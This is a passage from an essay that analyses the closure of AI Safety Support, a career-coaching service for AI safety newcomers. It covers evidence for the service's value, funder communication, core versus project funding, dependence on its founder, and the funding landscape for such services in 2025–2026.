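Most of the lessons from AISS's closure hold only if its services were worth funding, and there is little evidence that they were. AISS published no figures on how many of the people it coached later worked in AI safety, and thanks from its users can't replace those figures.

### Whether the services worked

The only known assessment by a funder is Evan Hubinger's 2021 write-up for LTFF, in the report by Bergal and colleagues, and it is mostly about Hepburn. Hubinger calls Hepburn "motivated, competent, and aligned", but has no strong view on what he should be doing and thinks he would also suit other operations jobs. Hubinger does not say whether the calls had changed anyone's plans. Open Philanthropy has published no known review of AISS.

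Open Philanthropy ran two surveys on what had influenced people's careers. In the 2020 survey, 217 people rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten on each measure because it feared that readers would think worse of the low scorers than the evidence justified. AISS had only started that May, so it could hardly have scored well.

The 2023 survey is a better test. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 329 people named the four things that had most influenced their careers. University groups came first, with 82 mentions, followed by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours with 66. AISS does not appear in the published table, which includes influences that only five people named.

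This counts against AISS only a little. Only six people named MATS, which had far more money. Open Philanthropy also chose respondents who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, while AISS mattered most to people without connections. Someone who heard about MATS from Hepburn would probably credit MATS. According to the analysis of the 2020 survey, counting only the largest influences favours deep effects on a few people over moderate effects on many, but one reason to do it is that people may overestimate how much the smaller events in their lives mattered.

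One result from 2020 is more encouraging for a coaching service. Specific people received about 30% of the credit among the influences that the analysts could categorise, while books, articles and blogs received about 15%. But those people included friends and colleagues, so the result does not show that one call with a stranger has much effect.

The closest comparison is Arkose, a non-profit that offered calls to experienced machine-learning professionals. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Only 52% gave feedback, and Arkose reported that 78% of those respondents said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone it spoke to. They answered immediately after the call, before they had time to act on it. A commenter asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications, and its closing announcement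 gives no such figures.

Even a good coaching service would struggle to show that it is worth funding. Suppose 200 people book a call in a year and 10% of them would have entered the field anyway. If the calls raise that to 12%, four more people enter the field. At the rate LTFF paid Hepburn in 2021, $50,000 a year, each extra person costs $12,500. But the funder sees only that 24 callers entered the field, not that 20 would have done so without a call, and chance alone could easily change the total by four.

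Selective programmes have the same problem with cause and effect, but they are easier for a funder to judge. MATS knows who its participants are, works with them for weeks and can point to their research. Coaching competes with such programmes for money. Bergal lists MATS, Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours among her team's largest grantees. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, so the funder does pay for it when it comes from a large organisation with a long record.

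AISS's services were cheap enough to be plausibly worth funding. But AISS had published hardly any evidence of their value, so preferring MATS did not mean ignoring evidence.

### Telling applicants where they stand

In his replies under the pause announcement, Hepburn wrote that better communication would greatly help applicants, however long decisions took. Knowing that LTFF was short of money would have helped him with the private donor.

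Arkose had a related complaint: over its last year it applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and to several minor ones, but got very little feedback, and often none. With little money left, it closed rather than redesign its work to suit funders without knowing their objections. When a commenter asked what had put funders off, Arkose could only guess that they feared bad outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety.

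Funders have reasons not to explain rejections. Doing so takes scarce staff time and can start an argument. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back that work. If they had also written detailed feedback, they would have made fewer grants.

Hepburn's request is easier to meet, because a fund can explain a delay without explaining its opinion of the project. Applicants may still repeat "on hold, but above our bar" to other donors as an endorsement, or wait months for money that never comes. A vague "still under review" would avoid this but tell the applicant almost nothing. According to Bergal and colleagues, LTFF approved half of the applications it considered in full between January 2022 and April 2023. An applicant who knew only that LTFF had not rejected them at first sight therefore had roughly even odds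 of approval.

### Project money and core costs

Judging from the grants and accounts, project grants can leave a charity's core work unfunded. Like Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund directed money through AI Safety Support Ltd that did not help AISS. In the first half of 2023, it recommended $269,000 through the charity for another hosted project, Holtman Systems Research. The fund called this "general support", but it was general support for Holtman's project. AISS ran out of money at around the same time.

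A donor who wants to fund Holtman's research has good reason to restrict the grant to that research. If funders had thought the coaching valuable enough, they could have paid for it directly, as LTFF did with the health coaching. The lack of core funding may therefore reflect funders' judgement of the services as much as a flaw in project grants.

General support does not guarantee survival either. In the same round that funded Holtman, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $683,000 in general support for Arkose, more than three times what it had recommended for AISS in 2021. Arkose still closed about two years later.

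### Deferring to one fund

Hepburn described how a donor held back because LTFF had not decided. The wider lesson is again an inference. If ten donors wait for one fund, the applicant effectively has one chance instead of eleven, and a delay by the fund has the same effect as a refusal from all of them.

Manifund, a platform that gives individual "regrantors" budgets to award as they see fit, argues that more people should make funding decisions. According to *Regranting in 2026* (2026), any one grantmaker knows a limited range of people and subjects, so outsiders will notice good projects that a professional misses. The paper adds that many people's first $100,000 of grants should do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each can start with the best project they know. Manifund has an interest in this argument, but it fits a small service whose users knew it better than its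 funders did.

Deference can still be sensible. LTFF had funded AISS twice and probably knew more about it than the donor did. And when funders decide independently, a bad project that applies to ten of them can get funded because just one is too optimistic. Bergal warns that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas or alienating potential sympathisers. Career calls are more likely to waste a salary than to do that kind of harm, so I would worry less about one optimistic donor funding them than funding a large public campaign.

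The donor could have asked LTFF, with Hepburn's permission, why it had not decided, instead of either copying LTFF or ignoring it.

### Depending on one or two people

AISS's calls stopped when Hepburn could not face another round of fundraising. A larger team might have let him step back while someone else carried on, though this too is an inference. AI Safety Camp's experience offers some support. In its *Funding case* for a tenth edition, the camp said that it had frozen a year's salary for three staff and lost its operations coordinator, and that without donations it might stop indefinitely. It had organisers left to ask for donations, and it was still raising money in 2026.

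But hiring more staff would have required more money, and AISS could not fund even one salary in 2023. Arkose also closed for lack of money, regardless of how its staff were faring. A cheaper precaution is to find a successor for each service before the founder is exhausted. Hepburn was still looking for someone to take over the Slack workspace when he announced the pause.

### Hosting without the services

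Hosting continued after the coaching ended, both at AI Safety Support Ltd and at Ashgro, the American charity Hepburn went on to run. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants through Ashgro, $455,000 for the research group Timaeus and $55,000 for another, Orthogonal. The fund's 2026 list includes five projects at Ashgro. Ashgro also advertised for an operations associate to help with the work.

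AI Safety Support Ltd, the old charity, has fared less well than the hosting service it provided. Holtman's project had moved to another host by 2024, and Open Philanthropy's last known grant through the charity dates from October 2024. Hosts often lose their most successful projects as they become independent. MATS had its own legal entity by 2024, and Timaeus had one by 2025. Projects can also choose among several hosts. For example, Convergence Analysis, the organisation behind *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, holds money for a handful of outside teams.

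Hosting survives because a project needs a host before it can receive grant money, and it can pay the host's fee from the grant. A student who wants career advice has no grant to pay from. This explains why hosting found paying customers and career advice did not, but it does not show that hosting did more for the field.

Ashgro, Hepburn's second organisation, helps to sustain some of the work that AI Safety Support could not afford. Its projects include AISafety.com and AISafety Info, two websites for people who want to learn about the field or join it. On Ashgro's home page, AISafety Info's coordinator, Plex, credits Ashgro with making the project possible by dealing with bureaucracy and helping to pay a team spread around the world.

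### Where the services went

AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation, took over much of the one-to-one guidance. Its volunteers hold "navigation calls" with newcomers. Using volunteers removes the need for a salary, but somebody still has to recruit them. *Volunteer projects*, a list on AISafety.com, carried the organisation's request for more helpers, including a webmaster.

Newcomers now have many other advisers to choose from. In *14 AI safety advisors you can speak to* (2025), Bryce announced an AISafety.com page listing organisations and individuals who offer calls, because many people did not know such calls existed. AISS had found a similar lack of awareness in its 2021 survey. The problem has persisted. *New homepage for AI safety resources*, which announced AISafety.com's redesign, reports that even among regular users, many knew only one or two of the site's ten resource pages.

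A commenter from AI Safety Quest replied that about a third of its calls could be a guided tour of that site. A better website might therefore replace part of what Hepburn did by phone. It cannot replace all of it, because a list of links does not provide a mentor, and Chris Lons notes that mentorship is among the most frequent requests on AI Safety Quest's calls.

AISafety.com also lists events and training programmes, which serves the same purpose as Hepburn's aisafety.training. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends the listing to newcomers and warns them that MATS has a lower acceptance rate than Harvard. Selective programmes reject most applicants, who then need advice about what else to try.

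The Slack and the links page show that a service can remain available with little upkeep. In December 2024, Linsefors still listed the Slack and directed job seekers to one of its channels. It is unclear whether the Slack got a new owner. Her links page directs overwhelmed beginners to AI Safety Quest, but it also recommends coaching from Arkose, which has since closed. The page also describes AISS with the words "that's us!" seventeen months after the pause.

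### Funding for such work in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving now spends heavily on field-building. Bergal's team, which now has 11 staff, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or nearly $14 million per current staff member. She thinks the work is badly underrated and wants more people to found organisations that do it. But a team with that much to give has little time to examine a request for one person's salary, so a small service may have to compete for the team's attention before it is considered for funding.

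A support service can apply to Coefficient Giving for funding. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a summary of its call for applications, says that individuals and organisations may seek money for full-time or part-time work and that most decisions take no more than three months. Applicants can plan around that timeline, though some may wait longer, as Hepburn did. Coefficient Giving is enthusiastic about field-building but does not support every project, as Arkose found.

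AISafety.com's *Funding* (2026) listed LTFF in March. In April 2026, LTFF announced that it was hiring new leadership and was in a transition that could delay its grants. The list also includes two Schmidt Sciences programmes, one offering up to $5 million and the other $300,000 to $1 million. Both fund technical research, so a coaching service would not qualify.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has become a more promising source of funding. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in its 2026 round. The round recommended $150,000 for AISafety.com, including $121,000 from Moskovitz, so the money behind Open Philanthropy is reaching a general service for newcomers by another route. It also recommended at least $227,000 for AI Safety Camp, which had earlier raised money from the public by promising that the fund would match each donation until 31 March.

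Smaller funders can move faster. BlueDot gives "rapid grants", and *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* describes one that went to Jen, a former Google employee whose post had invited laid-off technology workers to consider AI safety. In May 2026, she received 27 calls within 24 hours. BlueDot later counted five course applications that credited her post, which is a modest result but one that a funder can check.

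Regrants are better suited to starting a service than to keeping one going. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows $5.1 million spread over 331 grants, an average of about $15,400. At the rate LTFF paid Hepburn in 2021, the average grant would have covered his salary for less than four months.
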